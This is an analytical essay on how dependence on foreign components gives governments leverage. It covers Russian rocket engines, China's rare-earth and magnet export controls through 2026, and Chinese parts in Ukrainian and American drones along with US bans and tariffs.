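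Russia stopped deliveries and servicing in March 2022, after it invaded Ukraine and the United States imposed much heavier sanctions. By then it had delivered 122 engines, of which 24 remained unused, according to Rogozin's figures in the Indian newspaper Udayavani. According to Defense News' *US Air Force not concerned about Russia’s decision*, ULA said it had enough engines for every remaining Atlas V launch and could deal with technical problems without Russian help. A cut-off in 2014 might have delayed satellites for years, but the one in 2022 did little harm, partly because Russia had kept selling ULA the engines it needed in the years between.

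Russia also stopped delivering the RD-181, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *OneWeb Suspends Launches from Baikonur*. That engine powered another American rocket, the Antares, which carried cargo to the International Space Station. Northrop Grumman, which made the Antares, was less well prepared. It had engines for only two more flights and had to buy launches from its competitor SpaceX while it developed a new first stage.

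The RD-180 case supports the premise that buyers cannot replace some parts quickly, but weakens the premise that a threat wins concessions. It also shows how much Moran's rule depends on how one defines the market. Russia supplied every RD-180, but the Pentagon needed launches more than it needed the engine, and it could buy some launches on the Delta and, from 2015, on SpaceX's Falcon 9. The Delta was expensive and the Falcon 9 was new, but they gave Washington time to replace the engine.

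### Vetoing a use and stopping production

Some suppliers can forbid one use of a part while still selling it for other uses. The United States did this with the Kfir's engine, and Japan did it with ceramics for the Tomahawk. A supplier that stops all deliveries, as Russia did in 2022, can halt production of the whole product once the buyer's stock runs out.

A veto usually costs a supplier less than stopping all deliveries. Under a veto, General Electric could keep selling engines to Israel, and Israel could keep making Kfirs for itself. A supplier that stops all deliveries loses all the revenue and gives its customer a much stronger reason to pay for a replacement. Rogozin threatened a complete halt to try to obtain a veto, and the threat alone led Congress to start looking for another engine.

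A supplier can enforce a veto only if it can find out how the buyer uses the part. Ecuador could not have hidden a squadron of Kfir fighters, and the United States announces most of its rocket launches. Ordinary memory chips are much harder to trace. Japan could refuse a request for Tomahawk ceramics because it knew what they were for, but it probably could not have kept all its chips out of American weapons without cutting off civilian customers too.

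Moran's threshold is of limited help in distinguishing these four cases. All of them meet it on some reasonable definition of the market, but the supplier's government won a clear concession only in the case of the Kfir's engine. The threshold was meant to pick out markets for closer study, so false alarms are not a serious objection to it. People remember these disputes because a few suppliers controlled something important, so the cases cannot show whether buyers are safe below the threshold.

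A more serious problem is that a buyer can face a veto even in a market that passes Moran's test. If ten countries had offered Israel suitable engines for the Kfir, the market would have looked safe when Israel chose one. But once Israel had designed the aircraft around the J79, it would have needed American permission for every export, and it could have switched to another supplier only by redesigning the plane.

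## Rare earths and magnets as a bargaining tool

The disputes over engines and chips mostly concerned single programmes, such as one fighter or one rocket. Rare earths go into cars, aircraft, wind turbines and thousands of smaller products, so a government that controls their supply can put pressure on many countries at once. China has restricted exports of them, or threatened to, several times since 2010. These episodes are the best recent evidence on two premises of the claim, that withholding supplies hurts the buyer more than the supplier and that threatening to withhold them wins concessions.

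### Why refining matters more than mining

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Permanent magnets, which stay magnetic without an electric current, account for about 95 percent of rare earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Motors use these magnets to turn electricity into movement. The strongest common type is mostly iron, with some boron and two "light" rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium. Heat weakens it, so manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium, both "heavy" rare earths, to magnets for car motors and missiles.

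Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but they occur together, so miners cannot choose which ones they dig up. Monazite, a common ore mineral, holds about 27 times as much neodymium as dysprosium. It also holds a lot of lanthanum, whose oxide sold for about $1 a kilogram in 2025, compared with $73 for neodymium oxide.

Separating rare earths from one another is the hard part of producing them. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes it with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour, then repeats the step. If each step multiplied the ratio of the first element to the second by 1.5, a refinery starting with equal amounts would need 18 perfect steps to make the first 99.9 percent pure, and it would have separated only one pair. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, says separation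 can involve hundreds of stages. Other plants then turn the separated oxides into metals, alloys and then magnets.

China's share of output rises along this chain. The last column below shows the factor by which all other producers' combined output would have to grow to replace China's.

| Stage | China's share in 2024 (IEA) | Growth needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | 2.5 times |
| Refining | 91% | 11 times |
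| Magnets (sintered, the main type) | 94% | 17 times |

The first two rows cover only the four magnet metals, so the mining share is lower than Akimitsu's figure of 69 percent for all rare earths.

The United States has had a working rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass, California, for most of the past decade. But until 2025 the mine sent ore to China, because the rest of the supply chain was there.

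### How the industry moved to China

The Mountain Pass mine in California was the world's main source of rare earths from the 1960s to the 1980s. Then Chinese output grew and prices fell. In the 1990s a pipeline at the site leaked slightly radioactive waste water, which raised costs as profits were falling. The owner stopped separating rare earths in 1998 and stopped mining in 2002. Magnet-making also left the United States. In 1995 General Motors sold its magnet subsidiary, Magnequench, to a group that included Chinese investors, who later moved production to China.

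Chinese producers had a huge deposit at Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, low wages and low environmental costs. Rare-earth ores often contain thorium and uranium, and a company that can dump its waste saves the cost of storing it safely. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a policy paper on American exposure, also credits sustained subsidies and economies of scale. It cites an estimate that China invested $57 billion in critical minerals between 2000 and 2021, but that figure covers many minerals besides rare earths. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the industry's shift to China was due to subsidies and how much to low environmental costs.

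Value-added tax (VAT) refunds are one form of support that is easier to trace. Chinese prices for rare earths include 13 percent VAT. A magnet maker in China can reclaim the tax when it exports the magnet, but a foreign magnet maker that buys the raw material from China cannot. If the material costs $100 before tax, the firm in China in effect pays $100 and the foreign firm pays $113. Most countries refund VAT on exports, but China refunds it on magnets and not on the raw material, which gives foreign magnet makers a reason to move to China. China's share of magnet production rose from about half in 2005 to 94 percent in 2024.

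The state also controls output through annual quotas for mining and refining, and since 2024 only two state-backed groups have been eligible for them. When China raised the quotas in 2023 and 2024, prices fell and foreign projects struggled to attract investment, according to Sanderson. China can therefore defend its position by increasing supply as well as restricting it. It has also restricted exports of processing technology since at least 2002.

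China is itself vulnerable because it imports much of its heavy rare-earth ore from Myanmar. A rebel army there seized important mines in late 2024 and put a 20 percent levy on exports. In March 2025, shipments to China were 89 percent lower than a year earlier, though they soon recovered.

### The 2010 dispute with Japan

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Traders soon reported that Chinese customs officers were holding back rare earths bound for Japan, which bought close to 90 percent of its supply from China. Japan released the captain about two and a half weeks after the collision.

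Beijing never acknowledged an embargo, and there may not have been a complete one. China had cut its export quota for the year by about 40 percent in July, before the collision, so shipments would have fallen anyway. Amy King and Shiro Armstrong of the Australian National University later examined imports at Japanese ports and found no uniform drop after the collision. Some officials may have delayed cargoes without a national order, or Beijing may have given an order that ports followed unevenly.

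It is also unclear whether pressure over rare earths led Japan to release the captain. China had broken off high-level contacts and detained four Japanese citizens at about the same time. The release was a fairly small concession, and Japan refused China's subsequent demand for an apology and compensation.

The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. The quota cut and panic buying must account for much of the rise. Sanderson presents it as an effect of the embargo, but the period begins 20 months before the collision. Prices then fell steeply as buyers found ways to use less. Japan eventually cut its total demand for rare earths by 30 percent from the 2010 level, according to the IEA, and financed a supplier in Australia. In 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against China's export quotas and duties, and China dropped them.

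### Licences, 2023 to 2025

China's next restrictions were export licensing requirements, which are harder to challenge under trade law because China justifies them on security grounds. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military sensors. They are not rare earths, but China also dominates their supply. The move came ten months after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

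The outright ban on sales to the United States in December 2024 appears to have achieved little. Washington kept the chip controls that had prompted it, and some of the banned material still got through. Reuters reported in 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony, which the ban also covered, were reaching American buyers from Thailand and Mexico.

Magnets gave China much more leverage. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, MOFCOM began to require licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths. The rule covers the elements as metals, alloys, oxides and compounds, and magnets that contain them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Neodymium is not on the list, but a neodymium magnet needs a licence if it contains dysprosium or terbium.

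Exports fell sharply. Fortune (2025) reported that by early June, Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications known to the car-parts association CLEPA. Some manufacturers held about a week's stock of magnets, and Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan, according to *Divide and Rule?*, a briefing for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert (Evenett 2026).

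American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and agreed to cut tariffs. Washington had expected China to lift the licensing rule as well, and accused China of breaking its word when it did not, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group. The negotiators met again in London in June. A large Chinese magnet maker then received permission to export, and the United States withdrew some measures of its own, including limits on chip-design software. By July, magnet shipments to the United States had returned to their 2024 average.

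This looks like a successful threat, though China had also imposed very high tariffs on American goods, and Trump had other reasons to want a truce.

Sanderson suggests that China may also have wanted to keep scarce heavy rare earths at home, since the rule came a month after the collapse in supplies from Myanmar. The trade figures fit this quite well. In 2025, China exported more magnets than in 2024 but less of the seven controlled elements, as would a country that wanted to save its raw material and sell finished goods. If saving raw material was part of the motive, no foreign concession would have made China lift the rule entirely.

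### The October rules and the truce

In late September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced rules on foreign-made goods with as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare-earth content. It also added five more rare earths to its control list, along with processing equipment and technology.

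The rules would have been hard to apply. Under the MOFCOM notice, each seller would have had to declare to the next buyer what percentage of an item's value came from controlled Chinese material. For example, a motor maker in Germany would have given a declaration to a pump maker in Italy, which would have needed Chinese permission to export the pump to Brazil. Even before most of the rules were due to start, magnets sat in Chinese ports because exporters were unsure whether they needed a licence, according to the consultancy Project Blue.

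Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. On 30 October he and President Xi Jinping met near Busan, South Korea, and agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year and promised general licences, which cover many shipments to one customer. The United States delayed its rule on subsidiaries for a year. The deal also covered port fees, farm purchases and tariffs related to the drug fentanyl.

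Both governments had thus given up measures only weeks old. China escaped a rule that would have added thousands of companies to the American blacklist, but in that respect it was back where it had been in mid-September.

### What a licence application reveals

Beijing also learns about foreign buyers through the April licences, because applicants have to describe the end buyer and the use in detail. Sanderson reports that German carmakers had to provide a letter with each batch of magnets promising not to use them for military purposes, and argues that China is gaining a picture of Western supply chains that Western companies lack.

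That information lets officials aim later threats at particular buyers. They can refuse a licence to a factory that supplies an air force without cutting off carmakers. The general licences reportedly last a year and set a volume for each customer. If officials keep that volume close to what the customer uses, the customer will struggle to build up a stock.

American officials learn similar things about chip buyers. Officials in both countries rely on what the application discloses, and a buyer with military customers has a reason to omit them.

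### After the truce

In November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, and on 24 November it extended the pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, as Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reported. The April 2025 licensing requirements were never part of the suspension and remain in force.

Washington seems to have accepted China's export licences for rare earths. After the Busan summit, it said China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. After another summit in May 2026, it said only that China would address American concerns about shortages. Benchmark's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) interprets this change as implicit acceptance of the licences. China's own summary of the May meeting did not mention rare earths,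 according to S&P Global (2026).

China's magnet exports have recovered overall, but not to the United States. Evenett compared Chinese exports of magnets and pure metals from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same months in the four previous years. Worldwide magnet exports were 25 percent above the four-year average. Magnet exports to the United States were 9 percent below average, and it was the only major destination where they fell below the range of those four years.

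Those figures leave out oxides and other compounds, whose exports fell much further. China's exports of rare-earth compounds and metals to the United States dropped from 792 tonnes in the ten months to February 2025 to 56 tonnes in the ten months to February 2026, according to the Washington research group Silverado (2026). Yttrium, which protects jet-engine parts from heat, became especially scarce. The United States received 17 tons between April and December 2025, down from 333 tons in the eight months before the controls, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Some aerospace suppliers temporarily stopped production.

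In September 2026, China's magnet shipments to the United States reached a typical level for the second time in three months, but its worldwide exports of controlled compounds and metals were still well below normal, according to Silverado's *Rare Earth Trade Report (October 2026)* (2026). Some of the earlier American shortfall in magnets may have been voluntary, since American buyers were also importing more from Japan.

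#### Japan again

In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to Japan's military and to anyone who might strengthen it. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In February China's commerce ministry banned such exports to 20 Japanese organisations, including the space agency JAXA, and put 20 more on a watch list.

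Evenett finds no support for the claim that China cut off Japanese buyers, because Japan's magnet imports from China were 50 percent above their average. But two of the six months in that comparison came before the ban, and the figures again exclude compounds. Silverado's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026) found that Japan was receiving very little of the controlled compounds and metals in May, and still very little in September. So China kept selling Japan finished magnets while withholding much of the material that Japanese firms need to make their own.

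Takaichi did not retract the remark. Japan had far more at stake than in 2010, when it could satisfy China's first demand by freeing one man. A promise to stay out of a war over Taiwan would have affected Japan's security and its alliance with the United States.

#### The American rare-earth firms

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and other companies to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later MOFCOM banned dual-use exports to ten American organisations, according to SMM's *China Hits Back*. The ten included MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth, which is also trying to build a supply chain from mine to magnet. The ban applies to sellers in any country if the goods come from China.

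The Standard's *China targets US rare earth and other firms with export controls* (2026) reported that analysts called the controls largely symbolic because most of the ten targeted firms did little business with China. The controls could matter more if the suspended October rules took effect. Those rules also cover processing equipment, and the IEA notes that very few companies outside China make some of the machines that a new refinery or magnet plant needs.

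### What China gained

Withholding magnets hurts the buyer more than the seller, at least at first. The United States imported about 3.1 million kilograms of Chinese magnets in the six months after Busan, worth about $150 million at an assumed price of $50 a kilogram. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October rules would put more than $1.5 trillion of American output a year at risk. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since stocks and licences would keep some factories open, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed China's lost sales.

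The controls' drawbacks for China come later. CSIS argues that the controls have backfired by driving other countries to build supply chains without China. Those countries are investing, but most of the new plants will take years to complete, while the 2025 truces took weeks or months to negotiate. China can also slow its rivals by letting exports recover, because new mines and refineries depend on high prices. S&P Global reported that material from outside China could cost up to ten times as much, and that easier Chinese exports could threaten Western projects.

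Using rare earths and magnets as leverage probably helped China secure lower American tariffs in 2025 and a delay to the rule on subsidiaries. China also got Washington to tolerate a permanent licensing system. It has won no visible concession from Japan over Taiwan, or from the United States over the ban on gallium and germanium. China succeeded when it could disrupt large civilian industries and the other side could meet its demand by reversing a recent policy.

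China still uses rare-earth export licences to bargain. In October 2026 its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) offered to keep making them easier for European buyers to get and said it hoped Europe would help resolve licensing cases involving Chinese firms, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

The suspended October rules have probably been a better bargaining tool than full enforcement would have been. Most of the October rules had not yet taken effect when they helped China get the American rule on subsidiaries delayed, and China kept its magnet customers. Buyers took the threat seriously because the April licensing requirements had stopped car production a few months earlier. Threats not preceded by such a disruption, like the 2019 hints in Chinese state media that rare earths might become a weapon, seem to have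 achieved much less.

Even this threat deters only some US actions. It did not stop the Pentagon from listing Alibaba and BYD, and China responded with a narrow ban instead of reviving the October rules. VOA reported that in late November 2026, about six weeks before the pause was due to expire, Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. China said it reserved the right to take "necessary measures".

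## Chinese parts in Ukrainian and American drones

Rare-earth magnets are only one of the Chinese parts in a typical small military drone. *Drones* (Tollast 2025), a study for the think tank RUSI based on interviews with 18 experts, puts China's share of the world market for multirotor drones and their parts at about 80 percent. Ukraine and the United States are trying hard to reduce their dependence on China. Ukraine uses millions of drones a year against Russia, which buys from the same Chinese factories. The United States fears both spying and a cut-off of supplies.

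### Inside a small drone

Most Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot wearing video goggles usually flies into the target. The flight controller, a small circuit board, reads the drone's sensors and the pilot's commands. Speed controllers turn its instructions into power for the motors, usually four. Radios carry commands to the drone and send back video from its camera. To fly at night, the drone also needs a thermal sensor.

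*Building the Arsenal*, a 2025 Snake Island Institute study by Ukrainian researchers, surveyed 30 manufacturers about their suppliers. The table combines its findings with Tollast's.

| Part | Main suppliers | Price without China | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor and magnets | Chinese firms such as T-Motor; Motor-G in Ukraine, using imported magnets | About ten times as much for magnets | 18 months for Motor-G to develop a motor and start mass production; longer for magnets |
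| Battery | Chinese cell makers; Samsung of South Korea; Molicel of Taiwan | $90 to $130 for a Ukrainian pack with non-Chinese cells, similar to foreign packs | About a year for Ukraine to start assembling packs; no Ukrainian cells in prospect |
| Flight and speed controllers | SpeedyBee of China; Ukrainian assemblers | At least $180 for some pairs that meet US rules, against $70 for SpeedyBee's | One to two years for Ukraine to start assembly; much longer for the chips |
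| Radio | Chinese firms; Ukrainian assemblers | Up to ten times as much for video chips | Several years to make the specialised circuit boards |
| Camera | Foxeer and Caddx of China; Sony of Japan | Several times as much | Alternatives are already on sale |
| Thermal sensor | Mostly Chinese firms | Higher | Years, because it needs new factories |

Magnets add little to the cost of a drone, even at ten times the price. If a $500 drone contains 40 grams of magnets and their price rises from $50 to $500 a kilogram, the drone costs $18 more, an increase of less than 4 percent.

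Getting enough magnets is the harder problem. Tollast and the drone expert Michael Dewhirst estimate that the drones Ukraine and NATO have said they will buy could require 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. That is about 0.2 percent of China's expected output in 2025 but almost 30 percent of Europe's, which goes to carmakers first.

A hobbyist can build a drone motor by hand, but Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that it is hard to make 10,000 identical ones at an acceptable cost. Motor-G was close to making 100,000 motors a month in 2025. Ukraine's target of 400,000 FPV drones a month would require 1.6 million motors a month.

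Parts that Ukraine makes itself also depend on Chinese components. Ukrainian flight controllers often use European processors and Japanese motion sensors, but nearly all rely on a cheap Chinese chip, the AT7456E, to display speed and battery level on the pilot's screen. No Western or Japanese firm makes an equivalent. More powerful chips could do the job, but they cost more and are harder to integrate. Even the European processors may come from China, where their maker, STMicroelectronics, has expanded production. Tollast reports that 44 percent of companies in a 2024 BIS survey could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

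Thermal sensors are probably the worst bottleneck. Ukraine needs about 4 million a year and Europe makes about 600,000, according to Andrii Taganskyi of the Ukrainian camera maker Odd Systems, quoted in AP's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal*. Europe's entire annual output would meet Ukraine's needs for less than two months.

### How far Ukraine has localised production

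In 2022 almost all of Ukraine's drones were complete Chinese models. By 2026 Ukrainian firms did the final assembly on 99 percent of the country's drones, an analyst from the Snake Island Institute said in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. Yaroslav Azhniuk, head of the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, estimated in March 2026 that Ukraine made 80 to 90 percent of "first-level" components such as motors, radios and cameras, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian Defense Companies Moving To All Domestic Production Of Components*. He said the camera sensors and battery cells still came from China.

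These percentages do not account for Chinese components inside Ukrainian-made parts. A $500 drone with $400 of Ukrainian-made parts and $100 of Chinese ones would be 80 percent Ukrainian by this measure. But if Chinese chips, magnets and cells make up half the cost of the Ukrainian-made parts, China supplies $300 of the $500.

Customs figures probably understate Ukraine's reliance on Chinese drone parts, since many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China, according to AP. In those figures, China's direct share of Ukraine's imported drone parts fell from nearly 90 percent at the start of 2024 to 28 percent in the first eight months of 2026.

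Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told AP that a complete switch to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 percent and cut output by a similar amount. On a fixed budget, a 60 percent cost increase would reduce the number of drones by only 37.5 percent, so he seems to be allowing for shortages too. European governments have apparently accepted the dependence on Chinese parts for now. Ukraine has secured an exemption from EU rules so that it can buy Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026).

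### The sanctions on Skydio

In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in response to US arms sales to Taiwan. Skydio said its only customer in Taiwan was the national fire agency. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials told suppliers to cut ties with the company. One of them, a Chinese subsidiary of the Japanese group TDK, was Skydio's only battery supplier, and it stopped deliveries despite its Japanese ownership.

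Skydio limited customers to one battery per drone and said it did not expect new suppliers to be ready until spring 2025. The US military was among the customers affected, according to the Snake Island Institute. A crew with only one battery has to stop and recharge it after each flight of about half an hour, because it has no spares to charge while flying.

The company survived the shortage, and a year later the Snake Island Institute still described it as America's largest drone manufacturer. It had other possible suppliers because South Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese firms also make suitable cells. A ban on magnets would have been harder to work around.

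American law had not prepared Skydio for this. A defence act for 2020 barred the Pentagon from using drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras, camera mounts or operating software, but it did not mention batteries. Leaving them out made sense if the aim was to prevent spying, since a battery cell cannot send video, but it did nothing to protect against a cut-off in supplies.

China's sanctions on Skydio disrupted a supplier to the US Army and lost China a small customer, but won no visible concession. Skydio could not stop arms sales to Taiwan, and Washington continued them. The sanctions make more sense as a punishment, or as a warning to other companies, than as an attempt to bargain.

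### Limits on Ukraine, sales to Russia

China has tightened its controls on drone parts several times since 2023, most recently in the summer of 2026. China says the controls are meant to keep civilian drones out of the war, and they apply to Russia as well as Ukraine. In the Snake Island survey, 12 of the 30 manufacturers reported delayed deliveries from China. By early 2024 the prices of some components had tripled.

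Ukrainian firms get around the controls by buying through other countries. The head of the drone maker Vyriy said this added only 1 or 2 percent to the price, and that the delays mattered more. An executive at another company told AP that firms sometimes change the product descriptions on official paperwork.

Chinese goods have meanwhile kept reaching Russia. China's direct drone shipments to Russia were worth $14.5 million in the first half of 2024, 72 times the value of Ukraine's direct purchases, according to Tollast. That ratio is a poor guide to total supply, because Ukraine buys much of its Chinese equipment indirectly or as parts. Ukraine imported $135 million of drone parts in 2024, and China supplied 89 percent of such imports by value in the first five months of that year.

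The Chinese government may be favouring Russia deliberately, or failing to enforce its own rules. Or Chinese companies may simply be selling to whoever pays most.

Many of the known cases seem to have had commercial motives. Yakovenko was negotiating to buy the whole output of a Chinese factory, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers bought the factory itself. Ukrainians have also lost fibre-optic cable to higher Russian bids after the seller had accepted their offer. The cable lets a pilot control a drone without a radio signal that can be jammed. Chinese firms with Russian customers have also dealt with Ukrainians. After a large Russian customer bought one firm's production lines, that firm offered motors to Vyriy with almost no wait. Another supplier sold Vyriy antennas developed for Russia, on condition that Vyriy kept the deal private. Companies under orders to favour Russia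 would be unlikely to make such deals.

Western sanctions are weakly enforced. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese firms sent at least $67 million of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone producers, according to the Snake Island Institute.

The best evidence for state direction is the Skydio case, in which Beijing stopped one company's supplies within weeks. Tollast also cites reports that Chinese authorities pressed companies to restrict sales to Ukraine. If Beijing wanted to cut off supplies to Russia's best-known drone factories, it could surely do more than it has. But policing one battery maker is much easier than policing thousands of traders in ordinary motors, and the parts that get past export controls help Ukraine too.

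Most sellers are probably motivated by profit, while Beijing tolerates sales to Russia more readily than sales to Ukraine. President Zelenskyy has described the Chinese as "slightly on Russia's side". Figures on how many licences China refuses for each destination would help settle the matter, but China does not publish them.

Beijing has attached no public demand to its restrictions on Ukraine, so the case shows that it can do harm but not whether it can win concessions. It could do at least as much harm to Russia, which Western sanctions have left even more dependent on Chinese parts.

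### American bans and tariffs

The United States began by restricting what its own government could buy. The American Security Drone Act followed the Pentagon's ban, and it stops federal contractors from supplying drones from listed foreign makers or using them on federal contracts. Limits on Chinese critical minerals and materials in government purchases take effect on 1 January 2027, and a ban on Chinese-made chips takes effect on 23 December 2027, according to Defense Daily.

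The rules then spread to private buyers. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones, and foreign-made "critical components" for them, to its list of equipment that poses a security risk. The components include batteries, motors, cameras, radios and flight controllers, but only if they were designed mainly for drones. New models on the list cannot get the FCC approval they need for sale in the United States. Owners can keep flying their drones, and shops can still sell models the FCC had already approved.

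This was the first time the FCC had listed a whole category of equipment by where it was made, according to Mondaq's *Foreign-Produced UAS And Critical Components Added To FCC's Covered List*. The listing appears to cover drones that American companies make abroad, but it generally does not cover drones that foreign companies make in the United States. The FCC exempts drones the Pentagon has cleared and drones assembled in the United States with at least 65 percent domestic components by value. Both exceptions run until January 2028, according to ExecutiveGov's *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban* (2026). Companies that promise to move production to the United States can also apply for approval.

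A further rule, in force since 13 October 2026, addresses what the FCC calls the "component part loophole". The FCC now denies approval to a device containing "logic-bearing hardware" from a listed company if it would have refused the same device made entirely by that company. Logic-bearing hardware includes almost any digital chip or circuit board, but not wiring or plain battery cells (Holland & Knight, 2026). An American drone with a video-processing board from DJI, for example, could no longer get approval. The rule applies only to companies on the list, so it does not cover every Chinese chip, according to Dickinson Wright's *The FCC Looks Inside the Box*.

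Tariffs followed on 3 September 2026. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* sets a rate of 100 percent for drones over 25 kilograms, drones with thermal cameras, docking stations and certain critical parts. The rate is 25 percent for other drones and, from 9 February 2027, for a further group of parts. Tariffs are capped at 15 percent for products from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and the European Union, and at 10 percent for those from Britain, but only if substantially all of a product's critical components come from the United States or these partners.

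The new tariff adds $5,000 to the cost of a small thermal-camera drone from China priced at $5,000 before duty. The tariff on a Japanese equivalent is at most $750, unless the drone relies on Chinese motors and batteries, in which case the tariff could also be $5,000.

### Can bans build an industry?

The argument for the bans is that American drone makers need more orders to bring their costs down. The three leading American makers of small drones could together produce about 48,000 a year in mid-2025, by Tollast's count, and they struggle to win orders while DJI sells similar drones for less. If customers cannot buy a new Chinese model, some of them will buy an American one, and parts makers will have a reason to invest. There were early signs of this before the FCC's listing. In 2025 Unusual Machines arranged to buy Rotor Lab, an Australian motor maker, for $7 million to expand production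 in the United States. In 2026 BIS also relaxed its export controls on many American drones, which gives their makers a larger market.

In the meantime, customers pay more for American drones than for fairly similar Chinese ones. In 2022 the American-made Teal Golden Eagle cost $14,800, while a DJI drone with a thermal camera of the same resolution cost about $5,000. However, the Golden Eagle also met military standards for toughness and had strong encryption.

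The more serious objection is that American manufacturers are themselves large buyers of foreign parts. The proclamation that imposed the tariffs acknowledges that many depend heavily on foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries. A tariff on drones helps these firms, and a tariff on parts hurts them. Economists calculate the net result as the effective rate of protection:

e = (t − a × m) / (1 − a)

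Here t is the tariff on the finished product, m is the tariff on parts, and a is the share of the product's untaxed price that is spent on imported parts. The result, e, is the percentage change in what the manufacturer has left for wages, rent and profit.

Suppose a foreign drone costs $1,000 before duty, and an American rival spends $400 per drone on imported parts. Without tariffs, the American firm can charge $1,000 and have $600 left after paying for those parts. A 25 percent tariff on foreign drones lets it charge $1,250.

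| Tariff on parts | Cost of parts | Left for the American firm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | $850 | +42% |
| 25% | $500 | $750 | +25% |
| 100% | $800 | $450 | −25% |

In the last case the firm would be better off with no tariffs at all. This could happen, since the tariff is 25 percent on most small drones and 100 percent on some critical parts. The White House has softened the effect by letting firms with an approved plan for an American factory import parts free of the new duties while they build it. It has also delayed the duties by 180 days for drones that the Pentagon or FCC has already cleared, and for their components. The FCC's bar on new foreign models also lets American firms raise their prices by more than the tariff.

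Exemptions cannot fully solve the problem of timing. A ban takes effect on a set date, but a new cell or magnet plant takes years to build. Until those plants open, a police force that replaces its DJI drones with American ones may still depend on Chinese batteries, which Beijing can cut off as it did Skydio's.

The FCC's listing also treats a Japanese motor much like a Chinese one. *FCC Bans Import Of Foreign Drones And Critical Components* (Basile, 2026) reports that many in the industry doubt that parts from friendly countries carry a comparable security risk. Their objection is reasonable at least on supply, because it makes little sense to shut out suppliers that China does not control if the aim is to withstand a Chinese cut-off. The tariffs, with their lower rates for allies, fit that aim better.

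Ukraine did almost the opposite of the United States. In 2023 it abolished import duty and value-added tax on foreign drone parts and placed orders on a scale no peacetime government could match. Domestic production overtook imports the same year. But the tax break did not cover raw materials such as motor magnets, so a Ukrainian motor maker paid tax on its magnets while a competitor who imported finished Chinese motors paid none. The American exemptions could have a similar effect if they make it cheap to assemble drones from imported parts but give nobody a reason to make the cells and magnets domestically.

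## What it costs to end a dependence

The strongest objection to the claim that component dependence gives a government leverage is probably that using the leverage would end it. If buyers leave a supplier whenever its government threatens them, a threat could work at most once, because the customers would be gone before the next dispute.

The best evidence on ending a dependence comes from China's rare-earth restrictions of 2010. *Market structure and economic sanctions* argues that Japan adjusted well enough to escape most of the harm, although Chinese producers dominated the market. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) studied manufacturers around the world and found that after 2010, companies outside China patented many more ways to use less rare earth or none. Industries that relied heavily on rare earths then increased their exports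 faster than other industries in the same countries. China's own rare-earth users had no similar gain, so a worldwide boom in electronics probably does not explain the result.

But this adjustment took years, so the objection is mostly wrong about a single negotiation, though it is right over a decade. In Alfaro and colleagues' model, innovation eventually offsets almost all of the losses outside China, but other countries suffer considerable harm until technology changes. Prices stayed high for about five years after 2010, whereas the magnet shortage of 2025 helped China win concessions within months. American leverage also declines slowly. Russia began moving its banking away from the West after the sanctions of 2014, and Clayton and colleagues estimate that this roughly halved Western financial power over it by 2021.

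### Protection in advance

Some buyers protect themselves before anyone threatens them. In the simplest version of the model by Clayton and colleagues, all of them do. Their example is a financial network that becomes more useful as more countries join. Every government bans the network in advance and relies on a domestic alternative.

A country that leaves also makes the network less useful to everyone else, but it has no reason to take that loss into account. Suppose ten countries use a payment system run by an eleventh. Each gains $1 billion a year for every other user, or $9 billion in total. Each also makes concessions worth $2 billion, which leaves $7 billion. A national system would be worth $6.5 billion to each country, so all ten stay. Then one country quarrels with the operator and leaves. The other nine now keep only $6 billion each and would do better with national systems. If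 they all leave, every country ends up with $6.5 billion instead of $7 billion. Clayton and colleagues call this kind of spiral a "fragmentation doom loop".

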